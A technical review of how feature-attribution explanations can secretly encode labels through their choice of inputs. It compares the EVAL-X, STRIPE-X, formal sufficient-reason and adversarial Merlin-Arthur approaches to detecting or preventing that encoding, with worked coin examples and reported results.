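So EVAL-X ranks the best explanation first, as weak detection requires, but it lacks strong detection because it ranks the encoder above two explainers that do not encode. It scores the encoder higher without having learned the code, because the encoder shows each coin only in the cases where that coin is a good predictor.

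In the general proof of weak detection, an explainer's shortfall from the maximum on each input is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the label distribution given the whole input and the label distribution given only the values shown. This divergence is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions are equal, so an explainer reaches the maximum only if, for practically every input, the values it shows predict the label as well as the whole input does. Nothing else computed from the input, including the explainer's choice of which values to show, can then add information about the label.

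The proof depends on scoring by log-probability, but many evaluations report accuracy instead, including the one that gave REAL-X 86.7 percent. In the three-coin example, the best explanation and the encoder's explanation both lead the evaluator to the right answer 90 percent of the time, so accuracy can't distinguish them. In simulations by Puli and colleagues, several encoding explainers matched the best possible accuracy. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) likewise reports that deliberately encoded explanations of movie reviews did well on EVAL-X accuracy.

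### How a limit on length brings encoding back

The best explanation of the coins shows two of them. If the explainer may show only one, the encoder has the highest EVAL-X score of the explanations still allowed. Weak detection no longer helps, because it only ensures that no encoder gets the best possible score, and no one-coin explanation can reach that score. Such limits are common in practice because people want short explanations.

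Puli and colleagues tested REAL-X in a simulation with five inputs, one of which acted as a switch that decided which of two others mattered. REAL-X could show only one input, and in at least 80 percent of cases it made the same selection as the encoder that leaves out the switch. For each possible set of input values, Puli and colleagues directly picked the selection with the highest average log-probability, rounding continuous values. The objective itself therefore favored encoding, and the result was not due to a badly trained explainer network.

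At first sight this contradicts the 2021 results, in which REAL-X showed the control-flow input every time. The difference is the pressure to be brief. REAL-X normally has no hard limit and charges $\lambda$ per input instead. On the three coins, the objective then gives

- $-0.325 - 2\lambda$ for the best explanation,
- $-0.441 - \lambda$ for the encoder,
- $-0.693$ for showing nothing.

The best explanation scores highest if $\lambda$ is below about 0.116, the encoder scores highest between 0.116 and 0.252, and showing nothing scores highest above that. The exact thresholds depend on the data, but any problem with a switching input involves the same choice between including the switch and accepting the penalty, or leaving it out.

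For their synthetic data, Jethani and colleagues chose the $\lambda$ that gave the highest accuracy. On two of the three data sets this was 0.05, the smallest value they tried. For digits and X-rays they instead used the rule described earlier, which favors explanations with the fewest inputs. Accuracy under EVAL-X would not reveal a hidden switch, so the image results do not show whether REAL-X encoded in this subtler way.

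### STRIPE-X

Puli and colleagues respond by measuring encoding directly and subtracting it from the score. Encoding, as defined earlier, is a dependence between the label and the selection indicator $E_v$ given the values shown, and mutual information measures how strong such a dependence is. They define the penalty as

$$\phi(e) = \mathbb{E}_{(v,a)}\big[I(E_v; y \mid x_v = a)\big],$$

where $I(E_v; y \mid x_v=a)$ is the amount that learning $E_v$ reduces uncertainty about the label once the values $a$ are known, and the average runs over the explanations that the explainer produces. The penalty is zero exactly when the explainer does not encode. The new score, STRIPE-X, is the EVAL-X score minus $\alpha\,\phi(e)$, where $\alpha$ is a weight that the developer chooses.

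For the coin encoder, suppose $a=1$. Before learning whether the explainer showed $a$, the probability of heads is 0.7, and the uncertainty is 0.611 nats. If the explainer did show $a$, the probability is 0.9 and the uncertainty falls to 0.325. If it did not, $c$ must be 0, so $a$ is irrelevant and the uncertainty is 0.693. Each case occurs half the time, so

$$\phi = 0.611 - \tfrac12(0.325) - \tfrac12(0.693) \approx 0.102.$$

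By symmetry, the result is the same for the other values and for $b$.

| Explainer | Encodes? | EVAL-X | Penalty $\phi$ | STRIPE-X, $\alpha=2$ | STRIPE-X, $\alpha=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shows $c$ and the coin that $y$ copies | No | −0.325 | 0 | −0.325 | −0.325 |
| Shows only the coin that $y$ copies | Yes | −0.441 | 0.102 | −0.645 | −0.747 |
| Always shows $a$ | No | −0.611 | 0 | −0.611 | −0.611 |
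| Always shows $c$ | No | −0.693 | 0 | −0.693 | −0.693 |

With a weight of 2, the encoder ranks below the explainer that always shows $a$. It ranks last only when the weight is above about 2.5.

The theorem for STRIPE-X generalizes this. $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the label before seeing any of the input, and $H(y \mid x)$ is the uncertainty that remains after seeing all of it. A non-encoding explainer receives no penalty, and the values it shows can't make an ideal evaluator worse on average than guessing from base rates, so its score is at least $-H(y)$. An encoder's EVAL-X score is at most $-H(y \mid x)$. The difference between these bounds is $I(y;x)$, the information that the whole input carries about the label. Any penalty weight above $I(y;x)/\phi(e)$ therefore gives the encoder $e$ a lower score than every explainer that does not encode. For the coins, the formula gives a weight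 of about 3.6, though 2.5 was enough.

The lower bound also lets us test one explainer without comparing it to others. If its exact STRIPE-X score is below $-H(y)$, the explainer encodes. A score above $-H(y)$ doesn't rule out encoding, because the explainer may encode too little for the penalty to bring the score below that threshold.

In practice a developer has to estimate the penalty. Puli and colleagues train a second network to predict which selection the explainer made from the values shown, sometimes with the label and sometimes with a blank in its place. If the label improves the prediction, the selection must carry information about the label that the values don't, which is encoding.

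### Cats and dogs

Puli and colleagues tried the three scores on an image task with the same structure as the coins. Each image has two colored patches on the left and two patches on the right that each show a cat or a dog. The label is the upper animal if the upper left patch is blue and the lower animal if it is red.

The comparison includes two explainers that do not encode and three that do. The optimal explainer shows the color and the animal that the color selects, and the fixed one always shows the lower animal. The first encoder, the position code, shows the upper or lower color patch to signal dog or cat. The second works out the label from the whole image and shows whichever patch best supports that label, even if the patch had nothing to do with determining it. The third, the hidden switch, shows the animal that determines the label but leaves out the color. Higher scores are better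 in every column, and the weight for STRIPE-X is 20.

| Explainer | Encodes? | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | No | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Fixed | No | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Position code | Yes | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |
| Best-supporting patch | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| Hidden switch | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |

ROAR gives two encoders the same score as the optimal explainer. EVAL-X ranks the optimal explainer first and gives the position code −0.69, the score for guessing. But it ranks the other two encoders above the fixed explainer. Only STRIPE-X scores all three encoders below −0.69 and both non-encoding explainers above it.

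When REAL-X could show only one patch, its selections matched the hidden switch on every image in the data set. STRIPE-X flagged REAL-X on this data set and in the simulation.

STRIPE-X scored the hidden switch only narrowly below the fixed explainer, and that result depended partly on the large weight of 20. Dividing the gap between the switch's EVAL-X and STRIPE-X scores by this weight gives a penalty of about 0.023. The calculation used for the coins gives about 0.216 for this task if the networks could identify every animal, so the estimate captured only about a tenth of the encoding. With a weight of 5, the hidden switch would have scored about −0.53, above the fixed explainer.

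### One weight for every encoder

Puli and colleagues call STRIPE-X a strong detector, but their theorem promises less than the definition of strong detection asks for. The definition concerns one score, and so one weight, which has to work for all pairs of explainers:

$$\exists\,\alpha\;\;\forall e\;\;\forall e': \quad \text{score}_\alpha(e') > \text{score}_\alpha(e).$$

In the theorem the order is different. For every encoder $e$ and non-encoder $e'$ there is a large enough weight:

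$$\forall e\;\;\forall e'\;\;\exists\,\alpha^*\;\;\forall \alpha > \alpha^*: \quad \text{score}_\alpha(e') > \text{score}_\alpha(e).$$

The weight in the proof, $I(y;x)/\phi(e)$, grows without limit as the encoding becomes weaker. But a developer has to set the weight before training, without knowing which encoder will result.

The gap matters for optimization too, as a variant of the coin example shows. Limit the explainer to one input, and add a fourth input $u$, a random number between 0 and 1 that has nothing to do with the label. Without encoding, no explainer can do better than always showing $a$, which scores −0.611. Now take an explainer that usually shows $a$ but shows $b$ in two rare situations:

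- $c=0$ and $u$ is below a small number $\varepsilon$;
- $c=1$, the coins $a$ and $b$ match, and $u$ is below $2\varepsilon$.

In the first situation, the label copies $b$, so showing $b$ raises the score. In the second, the two coins predict the label equally well and the score doesn't change. The second situation balances the first, so the label matches $a$ 70 percent of the time whether or not the explainer shows $a$. The choice to show $a$ therefore reveals nothing.

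Only the choice to show $b$ is informative, because the label then matches $b$ 90 percent of the time instead of 70. The explainer makes this choice in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases, and the information that $E_v$ carries for $b$ is about $0.116\,\varepsilon$. The penalty is the product of the two, about $0.116\,\varepsilon^2$, while the gain in EVAL-X is about $0.169\,\varepsilon$. For any fixed weight, the gain therefore exceeds the weighted penalty when $\varepsilon$ is small enough. With a weight of 20 and $\varepsilon=0.03$, the encoder scores about −0.608, which is better than every explainer that doesn't encode.

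The gain from encoding is tiny for the coins, and a fixed penalty weight $\alpha$ limits encoding in general, though it doesn't eliminate it. Encoding can raise the EVAL-X score above that of a non-encoding explainer by at most $I(y;x)$. So if the explainer could have chosen not to encode, the best-scoring explainer has a penalty $\phi$ of at most $I(y;x)/\alpha$, and a higher weight lowers this limit. For the coins with a weight of 20, the limit is about 0.018 nats, compared with 0.102 for the full encoder.

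The objection also has less force in two situations. If the explainer may show as many inputs as it likes, the best explanation under EVAL-X incurs no penalty, so it also ranks first under STRIPE-X at any penalty weight. If the inputs can take only finitely many values and the explainer doesn't randomize, there are finitely many possible encoders, so some weight is high enough for all of them. But for realistic inputs the number of encoders is enormous, and nobody knows how to find that weight.

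Puli and colleagues warn that a small weight lets some encoders through, while a large one can give a non-encoding explainer a bad score if the penalty estimate is slightly off. They used 20 in all their experiments because it separated the encoders and non-encoders they had built. That is a reasonable way to calibrate a test, but it gives little assurance that the same weight will catch an encoder that training discovers.

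### Training against the penalty

All the STRIPE-X results come from scoring finished explainers. Puli and colleagues left it to future work to train an explainer to maximize STRIPE-X, and suggested REINFORCE-style gradients, which use the scores of sampled selections to estimate how to change the explainer. As of October 2026, no one appears to have published such a training run, so there is no direct evidence on whether STRIPE-X withstands optimization.

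EVAL-X needs only one evaluator for all explainers, but the penalty depends on how often a particular explainer makes each selection. Whenever training changes the explainer, the network that estimates the penalty goes out of date. The developer has to keep retraining it on the explainer's outputs, and the explainer may avoid the penalty by using codes that the network has not yet learned to detect. Puli and colleagues describe an alternative that avoids retraining. A generative model produces complete inputs that fit the values shown and a given label, and running the explainer on them shows how often it would make the same selection. However, the generative model has to be accurate for every set of values that the explainer might show.

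Other researchers have tried to prevent encoding without such a penalty. Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, object that the evaluator in REAL-X must predict well from any subset of inputs, and that the number of subsets grows exponentially with the number of inputs. They return to co-training but fill hidden inputs with random draws from the data instead of a fixed marker or zero. They argue that if the draws fit the values shown, the evaluator can't tell real values from replacements, so leakage is impossible. In practice they draw each input separately, which doesn't guarantee that fit, but they report no leakage in their experiments.

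The three-coin example suggests that this argument is incomplete. Because the coins are independent, drawing each replacement separately is already ideal. Suppose the explainer keeps only the coin that the label copies and replaces the other two with fresh flips. If the evaluator sees heads for both $a$ and $b$, one of them must be the real coin, so a co-trained evaluator learns to give heads a probability of 0.9. If they differ, it gives even odds. The average score is about −0.509, better than the −0.611 for always keeping $a$. Random replacement hides which coin the explainer kept, but encoding still improves the score when the explainer can keep only one coin.

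A more restrictive approach limits the information the explainer can use to select inputs. The method in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) starts with every input hidden and reveals inputs in steps. At each step, the explainer uses only the values already revealed to choose whether to stop and, if not, what to reveal next. It can't undo earlier choices. The probability of ending with a given selection therefore depends only on the values in that selection, so the selection adds no information about the label beyond those values. This holds however strongly training optimizes the score and whichever evaluator provides it.

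On the three coins, such an explainer can produce the best explanation by revealing $c$ first and then the coin that $c$ points to. If it may show only one coin, it can score no higher than −0.611, because it would have to see $c$ to know which of the others to show. The guarantee also removes much of the advantage of a trained explainer, which normally examines the whole input before deciding what matters, because this one must make its first choice without seeing any of it.

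## The case for explanations whose sufficiency can be proved

The evaluators described so far estimate how likely each label is, and an explainer can sometimes improve that estimate through its choice of inputs alone. Some researchers replace the evaluator with a procedure that either proves that the values of the chosen inputs fix the task model's output, whatever the other inputs are, or rejects the explanation. An explanation that passes cannot encode the output, no matter how strongly the explainer was optimized, but only if the proof covers every input that can occur. For neural networks, researchers usually prove only that small changes to the hidden inputs leave the output the same, and an explanation can meet that weaker standard while still encoding the output.

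### Sufficient reasons

Write $f(x)$ for the class that the task model assigns to input $x$. A set of inputs $S$ is a sufficient reason for that output if

$$f(z) = f(x) \quad \text{for every input } z \text{ with } z_S = x_S.$$

If $S$ is a sufficient reason, changing the inputs outside $S$ never changes the class. Sufficient reasons are also called abductive explanations. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) traces the study of these explanations to 2018 and interprets each one as a logical rule.

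For example, suppose a task model applies the three-coin rule without noise, so it outputs $a$ if $c=1$ and $b$ if $c=0$. On the input $a=1$, $b=0$, $c=1$, the output is 1. Showing $a$ alone is not sufficient, because the model would output 0 if $c$ were 0. Showing $a$ and $c$ is sufficient, because the model ignores $b$ when $c=1$. This gives the rule "if $a=1$ and $c=1$, output 1". No other pair is sufficient for this input. If $b$ were also 1, $a$ and $b$ would be a second sufficient reason, because the output would be 1 whichever coin the model copied.

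The full set of inputs is always sufficient, so researchers look for small sets. A sufficient reason is subset-minimal if dropping any input would make it insufficient, and cardinally minimal if no other sufficient reason is smaller. A subset-minimal reason may not be cardinally minimal. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a classifier with three inputs, where the second and third together form a subset-minimal reason although the first is sufficient by itself.

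### Why exact sufficiency excludes encoding

An explanation encodes the output if its selection adds information about the output beyond the values shown. Suppose the explainer shows the selection $v$, and $v$ is a sufficient reason. Every input with the same values $x_v$ then gets the same output. So once a reader knows $x_v$, the output is a constant, and a constant is independent of everything, including the indicator $E_v$ for whether the explainer made this selection:

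$$f(x) \perp E_v \mid x_v.$$

The argument assumes nothing about the explainer, which may be very large, may randomize, and may have reached the maximum of its training objective.

When explanations of the three coins could show only one coin, EVAL-X gave its highest score to the encoder. A proof procedure rejects every one-coin explanation, including the encoder's, because no single coin determines the output. Under this limit, the explainer therefore cannot produce an explanation that passes.

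However, an explainer can also encode the output by refusing to explain. Suppose a model outputs 1 when both of its two inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. Any input that is 0 is a sufficient reason for an output of 0, but a sufficient reason for an output of 1 must include both inputs. If explanations can show at most one input, the explainer has to refuse exactly when the output is 1, so refusing reveals the output. The guarantee therefore requires that the explainer can always show a sufficient reason, however long.

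### What the choice of reason can still reveal

When an input has several sufficient reasons, the choice among them can carry information about something other than the output. If all three coins are heads, the explainer could show $a$ and $b$ for patients from one hospital, and $a$ and $c$ for patients from another. If the reason doesn't have to be minimal, the explainer can also add unnecessary inputs. Choosing which of 100 leftover inputs to add can carry up to 100 bits.

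Such leaks can occur even when the explainer makes no choices. Suppose a fixed procedure starts with all three coins and drops each one it can, trying $c$ first. It drops $c$ whenever $a$ and $b$ match. A reader who knows the procedure and sees $a=1$ and $c=1$ can infer that the hidden coin $b$ is 0. This reveals nothing further about the output, but the reader learns more from the explanation than the values it shows.

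The guarantee also covers only the output that the procedure checks. If the task model ignores a measurement that predicts the true diagnosis, the explainer could use that measurement to choose among sufficient reasons, and so encode the diagnosis. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) notes that ordinary abductive explanations preserve the predicted class without constraining the model's confidence. It extends the check to enforce a minimum confidence that the user sets.

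### Checking trees and neural networks

Sufficiency is simple to check for a single decision tree. The check follows the shown values down the tree and takes both branches wherever the tree tests a hidden input. The shown inputs are sufficient if every leaf reached this way gives the same class.

Boosted trees add up the outputs of many trees, so the check must consider combinations of leaves. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* describes the usual approach, which translates the model into logical formulas. A solver then looks for an input that has the shown values but gets a different class. If none exists, the shown values are sufficient.

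Proving that an explanation is sufficient for a neural network requires a verifier, a program that proves properties of the network over a whole region of inputs. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) describes how a common type works. The verifier computes a lower bound on the gap between the network's score for the predicted class and its score for any other class. If the bound is above zero, the class can't change anywhere in the region. If not, the verifier picks a unit that could be either on or off, splits the problem into those two cases, and tries again. Meanwhile it searches for a counterexample. The number of cases can grow exponentially, so developers set a time limit.

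A standard procedure for finding a small reason starts with every input fixed and tries to free them one at a time. An input stays free if the verifier proves that the class stays the same, and goes into the explanation if the verifier finds a counterexample or runs out of time. Timeouts therefore make explanations longer but never insufficient. Freeing several inputs at once requires a joint proof, because two inputs can each be irrelevant alone and still matter together. For example, if a model outputs 1 when either of two inputs is 1, and both are 1, changing one of them to 0 leaves the output the same, but changing both does not.

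Finding the smallest reason is much harder than finding a subset-minimal one. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* that finding the smallest reason for general networks takes exponentially many verifier queries in the worst case, and that each query is NP-hard.

Special architectures reduce this computation. A neural additive model runs a separate small network on each input and adds up the results. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) reduces the number of queries for such models from exponential to logarithmic. But such a sum cannot represent the three-coin rule, in which the effect of $a$ depends on $c$. The reduction therefore comes from excluding control-flow inputs, which are behind some of the hardest cases of encoding. Refaeli and colleagues prove that the problem becomes as hard as before if each small network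 can take several inputs, even if that number is bounded. They give efficient methods for cases where few of these groups of inputs overlap, or for a stricter definition of sufficiency.

### How large the networks can be

The table below shows recent results on how quickly explanations grow. Here $\varepsilon$ is the most that each hidden pixel may change, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). CIFAR-10 is a collection of small color photographs.

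| Task model | Images | $\varepsilon$ | Pixels in the explanation | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network (Boumazouza and colleagues) | MNIST | 0.05 | 114 of 784 | 34 seconds |
| Three-layer convolutional network (De Palma and colleagues) | MNIST | 0.25 | 248 of 784 | 45 minutes |
| Seven-layer convolutional network (De Palma and colleagues) | MNIST | 0.25 | 452 of 784 | 4 hours |
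| Small residual network (Boumazouza and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 0.008 | 548 of 1,024 | 32 minutes |

The seven-layer network has 17.2 million parameters, and its developers had trained it to be robust, which makes proofs easier. The verifier found no counterexample for any of the 452 pixels in the explanation, so each is there only because a query timed out. De Palma and colleagues propose keeping unresolved pixels separate and letting them vary in later queries, which makes counterexamples easier to find. Their method took 74 minutes per image and gave explanations of about 457 pixels, 207 of which had counterexamples. These figures are averages over only three images.

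Exact methods ran out of time or memory on the residual network, so Boumazouza and colleagues used faster, looser bounds. These still prove sufficiency but leave in pixels that a tighter proof might remove. The table gives the result of their main search, while for the complete procedure they report an average of 783 pixels.

*Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) extends logical explanations to any network without loops, including deep convolutional ones. But *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* states that verification does not yet scale to state-of-the-art models.

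### Proofs about small changes

All the results in the table limit how far hidden pixels may move from their actual values. One reason is to reduce computation. Another is the common objection that exact sufficiency covers unrealistic inputs. If hidden pixels may take any value, the proof has to cover images with pure static around the visible pixels, and an explanation may need hundreds of extra pixels just to rule out images that no camera would produce.

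However, the derivation given earlier fails under this limit, because it requires every input with the same shown values to get the same output, and a local proof covers only inputs close to $x$. If a digit classifier is so robust that no change within $\varepsilon$ affects its output on any image, then every set of pixels passes the check, including a single pixel whose position encodes the digit, as in L2X.

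Requiring minimality blocks that code, because the minimal reason for a robust image is the empty set, but some encoding is still possible. For example, a model might have one input, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and output "yes" when the input is above 0.3. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the minimal reason is empty unless the input lies within 0.1 of the threshold. The chance of "yes" is 70 percent over all inputs but 75 percent among those with an empty reason, so an empty reason carries a little information about the output.

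A proof that covered all realistic inputs, but not static, would still rule out encoding, because the argument only requires the output to be constant over inputs that can occur. But the proof would need a formal description of which inputs are realistic, and writing one for photographs is itself a hard modeling problem.

### Networks that output their own reasons

Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, avoid the search by training a network to output a reason with each prediction. The network has a prediction component $h_1$ and an explanation component $h_2$, which share their hidden layers. For each input, $h_2$ gives a number between 0 and 1, and the selection $S$ contains the inputs whose number is at least 0.5. The network then runs a second time with the values in $S$ kept and the others replaced.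 Training minimizes

$$L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda L_{\text{faith}} + \xi L_{\text{card}}.$$

The first term penalizes wrong predictions on the original input. The second penalizes predictions on the masked input that differ from the original prediction. The third is the sum of the numbers from $h_2$, which favors short explanations. Bassan and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1 and tuned only $\xi$.

They replaced the hidden inputs in three ways. Baseline masking uses a fixed value, such as zero for pixels or a mask token for words. Probabilistic masking draws random values. Robust masking uses an adversarial attack, which repeatedly adjusts the hidden pixels within $\varepsilon = 0.12$ to try to change the prediction. The table gives the average share of inputs shown and the share of test cases in which the prediction stayed the same under the same kind of masking. IMDB contains movie reviews,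 and SNLI contains sentence pairs for judging whether one sentence follows from the other.

| Data and network | Masking | Inputs shown | Prediction survived | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, feed-forward | Robust | 1.42% | 99.28% | +0.15 |
| MNIST, feed-forward | Probabilistic | 0.65% | 99.11% | +0.36 |
| MNIST, feed-forward | Baseline | 23.69% | 96.52% | −1.26 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Robust | 12.99% | 90.43% | −1.96 |
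| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Robust | 0.46% | 80.88% | −4.7 |
| IMDB, BERT | Baseline | 28.96% | 98.05% | −0.89 |
| IMDB, BERT | Probabilistic | 49.7% | 95.67% | −0.87 |
| SNLI, BERT | Baseline | 39% | 95.88% | −0.32 |
| SNLI, BERT | Probabilistic | 53.69% | 95.35% | −0.61 |

The explanations take a tiny fraction of a second to produce, while SIS, an existing search method, takes more than four minutes per ImageNet image. But Bassan and colleagues tested sufficiency rather than proving it. When one attack fails to change the prediction, another might still succeed, and on ImageNet the attack they used succeeded for about one explanation in five.

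The training also recreates the conditions for encoding. The prediction component acts as a co-trained evaluator, because it learns from masked inputs that the explanation component has selected. Under baseline masking, it could learn to infer the class from the choice of visible inputs, and the test would count the result as sufficient. Under robust masking, the second run still receives almost the whole image, because no hidden pixel changes by more than 0.12. A small selection may then mean only that the network is robust. Bassan and colleagues measured time, size and sufficiency, none of which would reveal encoding.

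The results also depend on the choice of test. On MNIST, explanations from Anchors, another search method, passed 97.5 percent of the robust tests but only 16.1 percent of the baseline tests.

A trained explainer could propose a selection, and a verifier could check it with one query instead of one per pixel. This might be practical for the digit network, but ResNet-50 and BERT are larger than any network in the verified results above.

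### Sufficiency with high probability

Exact reasons are often too long to read, and *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) notes that critics consider the condition overly strict. The usual relaxation requires the output to stay the same only with probability at least $\delta$ when the hidden inputs come from some distribution $\mathcal{D}$:

$$\Pr_{z \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[f(z) = f(x) \mid z_S = x_S\big] \ge \delta.$$

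This allows shorter explanations but makes encoding possible again. In the noise-free coin example, an input with $a=1$ gets the output 1 with probability 0.75 and the output 0 with probability 0.25. At $\delta = 0.75$, the explainer may therefore show $a$ alone when the output is 1, but not when it is 0. A reader who knows this requirement and sees only $a=1$ can be certain that the output is 1, although $a=1$ by itself gives that output a probability of only 0.75.

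The same reasoning applies to any $\delta$ between one half and 1, provided $\mathcal{D}$ matches the real data. Every reason that meets the relaxed condition but not the exact one encodes the output, because the explainer may use it only when the actual output is the likelier one. The threshold limits how much the selection reveals. At $\delta = 0.99$, the selection raises a reader's confidence from at least 99 percent to certainty. The threshold no longer sets this limit if $\mathcal{D}$ differs from the real data, for instance because it draws every pixel uniformly.

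In many methods, the relaxation also replaces the proof with an estimate. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) points out that Anchors estimates the probability by sampling and does not guarantee a nearly shortest explanation. Even for linear models, *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025) uses random sampling and lets the probability miss its target by a small amount. An explainer trained to pass such a check would again be optimizing against an estimated score.

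## The case for evaluators trained against an adversary

Proofs of sufficiency work only for small networks, and an independent evaluator has to learn to predict from every possible subset of inputs. A third approach trains the evaluator on the explainer's selections, but also against a second explainer that selects inputs to mislead it. If showing one pixel signals a "3" and showing another signals an "8", the second explainer can show the "8" pixel on an image of a 3. The evaluator will then misclassify the image unless it stops relying on this code.

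*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) turns this idea into a lower bound on how much the shown values reveal about the label. The bound depends on how well the adversary finds misleading selections compared with how well the explainer finds helpful ones. In general, nobody can measure this relative ability from data.

### Checking the words left out

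The approach began with a text classifier that Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola introduced in 2016. It has two networks. The first selects a few words from a text as the rationale, and the second predicts the label from those words alone. Both are trained to make the prediction accurate, so the first is an explainer and the second is a co-trained evaluator.

Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, describe a code that this training permits. The explainer shows only the first word of a text when the label is negative and only the last word when it is positive. To block such codes, they added a third network, the complement predictor, which tries to recover the label from the words that the explainer leaves out. The explainer incurs the penalty

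$$\max\{L_p - L_c + h,\; 0\},$$

where $L_p$ is the evaluator's prediction loss, $L_c$ is the complement predictor's loss and $h$ is a margin. The penalty disappears only when the complement predictor does worse than the evaluator by at least $h$. Under the first-word code, the complement predictor receives almost the whole text and predicts well, so the explainer pays.

The effect was largest on an explainer that was especially prone to encoding because it first predicted the label from the full text and then used that prediction to choose words. On beer reviews, with 10 percent of the words shown, people had also marked 68.4 percent of its selected words as relevant. Adding the complement predictor raised this to 85.7 percent and lowered accuracy only from 87.1 to 86.2 percent. The unselected words still held plenty of information about the label. On a harder set of reviews, the complement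 predictor recovered the label from them 73.6 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for guessing.

The complement predictor misses any code whose explanations include all the informative words. In the three-coin example, the encoding explainer shows only the coin that the label copies. As in the earlier analysis of ROAR, the two remaining coins carry no information about the label. The evaluator is right 90 percent of the time and the complement predictor 50 percent, the same as when the explainer also shows the switching coin $c$, and the encoding explanation is shorter. Wäldchen and colleagues give a similar case with film reviews, in which the explainer adds the word "The" as a signal to the evaluator to reverse the meaning of "good" or "bad".

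### Attacking the evaluator

Another kind of adversary attacks the evaluator itself. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) argue that the selection game needs such an attack even when the data contain no misleading correlations, because encoding, as defined earlier, can still arise. Suppose full stops are equally common in positive and negative reviews, but the explainer happens to show them more often for positive ones. Full stops then predict a positive label in the evaluator's training data. The evaluator learns this correlation, and its success rewards the explainer for showing more full stops in positive reviews, which strengthens the correlation.

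To illustrate the problem, Liu and colleagues trained an explainer only to keep its selections short and connected, so it picked a more or less random tenth of each review. An evaluator trained on these fragments reached about 95 percent accuracy on its training data. A classifier trained on full reviews got only about 58 percent on the same fragments, so they contained little real sentiment. The evaluator's high accuracy did not carry over to validation data. It may have achieved much of that accuracy by memorizing individual reviews, which is a different fault from learning a code that works on new ones.

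The remedy adds an attacker, a network that selects words from the same review to make the evaluator predict the wrong class. The evaluator learns to predict the correct label from the explainer's words and, at the same time, to give every class the same probability when it sees the attacker's words. If the evaluator has come to treat a full stop as a sign of a positive review, the attacker can select full stops from negative reviews, and the evaluator then learns that full stops don't indicate either class.

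An attacker can also find genuine evidence for the wrong class, such as a word of praise in a bad review. Liu and colleagues prove that the evaluator still gives praise at least a 0.75 probability of being positive if praise is at least as common in positive reviews as in negative ones. In the worst case, praise is equally common in both, so half of the evaluator's examples of praise have a target of 1 and half have a target of 0.5, which average 0.75.

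The attacker improved agreement with human annotators in all nine beer-review settings tested, raising the F1 score by 0.9 to 9.0 points. F1 combines the share of selected words that people marked with the share of marked words that the explainer selected. On hotel reviews about service, F1 rose from 33.5 to 47.1 while accuracy went from 97.5 to 97.0 percent, so accuracy did not show which explanations were better. Each text result comes from a single training run.

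The attacker succeeded in most cases against an ordinarily trained evaluator. After the remedy, its success rate hovered around 50 percent, which Liu and colleagues interpret as the evaluator guessing on the attacker's words. This evaluator cannot decline to answer, so guessing is the closest it can get to abstaining. Their proof that an attacker can always expose a learned code assumes that the attacker has unlimited flexibility.

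### Merlin, Morgana and Arthur

Wäldchen and colleagues let the evaluator abstain, and they derive a guarantee from how often it fails. They name their networks after the parties in a protocol from complexity theory, in which a powerful but untrusted prover, Merlin, sends evidence to a limited verifier, Arthur.

- Merlin, the helpful explainer, selects part of an input so that Arthur will classify it correctly.
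- Morgana, the adversarial explainer, selects part of an input so that Arthur will give the wrong class.
- Arthur, the evaluator, receives one selection without knowing which explainer made it, and answers with a class or "don't know".

Suppose the task is to tell photographs of boats from photographs of islands, and both contain sea and sky. Merlin and Arthur could settle on a code in which sea means "boat" and sky means "island". Morgana can then show the sky from a photograph of a boat, and Arthur answers "island". To avoid such errors, Arthur learns to answer "don't know" to both sea and sky. The code no longer works, so Merlin has to show something that only boats have.

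$A$, $M$ and $\hat M$ denote Arthur, Merlin and Morgana, and $c(x)$ denotes the true class of input $x$, which is either $1$ or $-1$. A trained classifier's completeness error $\epsilon_c$ is the share of inputs for which Merlin fails to get the right class from Arthur, and its soundness error $\epsilon_s$ is the share for which Morgana gets Arthur to give the wrong class. An answer of "Don't know" counts as a failure for completeness but not for soundness. Each error is calculated separately for the two classes and the higher value is used, so good performance on one class can't mask poor performance on the other.

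During training, Arthur minimizes $(1-\gamma)L_M + \gamma L_{\hat M}$, where the two losses measure its errors on Merlin's and Morgana's selections. Wäldchen and colleagues set the weight $\gamma$ above 0.5 to favor soundness.

The noise-free coins illustrate what the adversary adds. If Merlin shows only the coin that the class copies and Arthur repeats its value, the completeness error is zero. But whenever $a$ and $b$ differ, Morgana can fool Arthur by showing the other coin, so the soundness error is 50 percent. If Merlin also shows $c$, and Arthur abstains unless it sees $c$ together with the coin that $c$ points to, both errors are zero.

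Arthur has to judge each selection by itself. In debate, a related proposal from 2018, the evaluator sees evidence from both sides at once. Wäldchen and colleagues construct a data set where this lets Merlin and Arthur use a code. Each input is a pair of neighboring numbers, and every number occurs once in each class, so no single number is informative about the class. Merlin always shows the smaller number, so Arthur can infer the larger one even if Morgana doesn't show it, and he classifies every input correctly.

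### The bound

The bound concerns the precision of Merlin's selections. Take an input $x'$ and whatever Merlin shows of it, then look at all the inputs $x$ that have the same values in the same places. Precision is the share of these that belong to the same class as $x'$, averaged over all $x'$:

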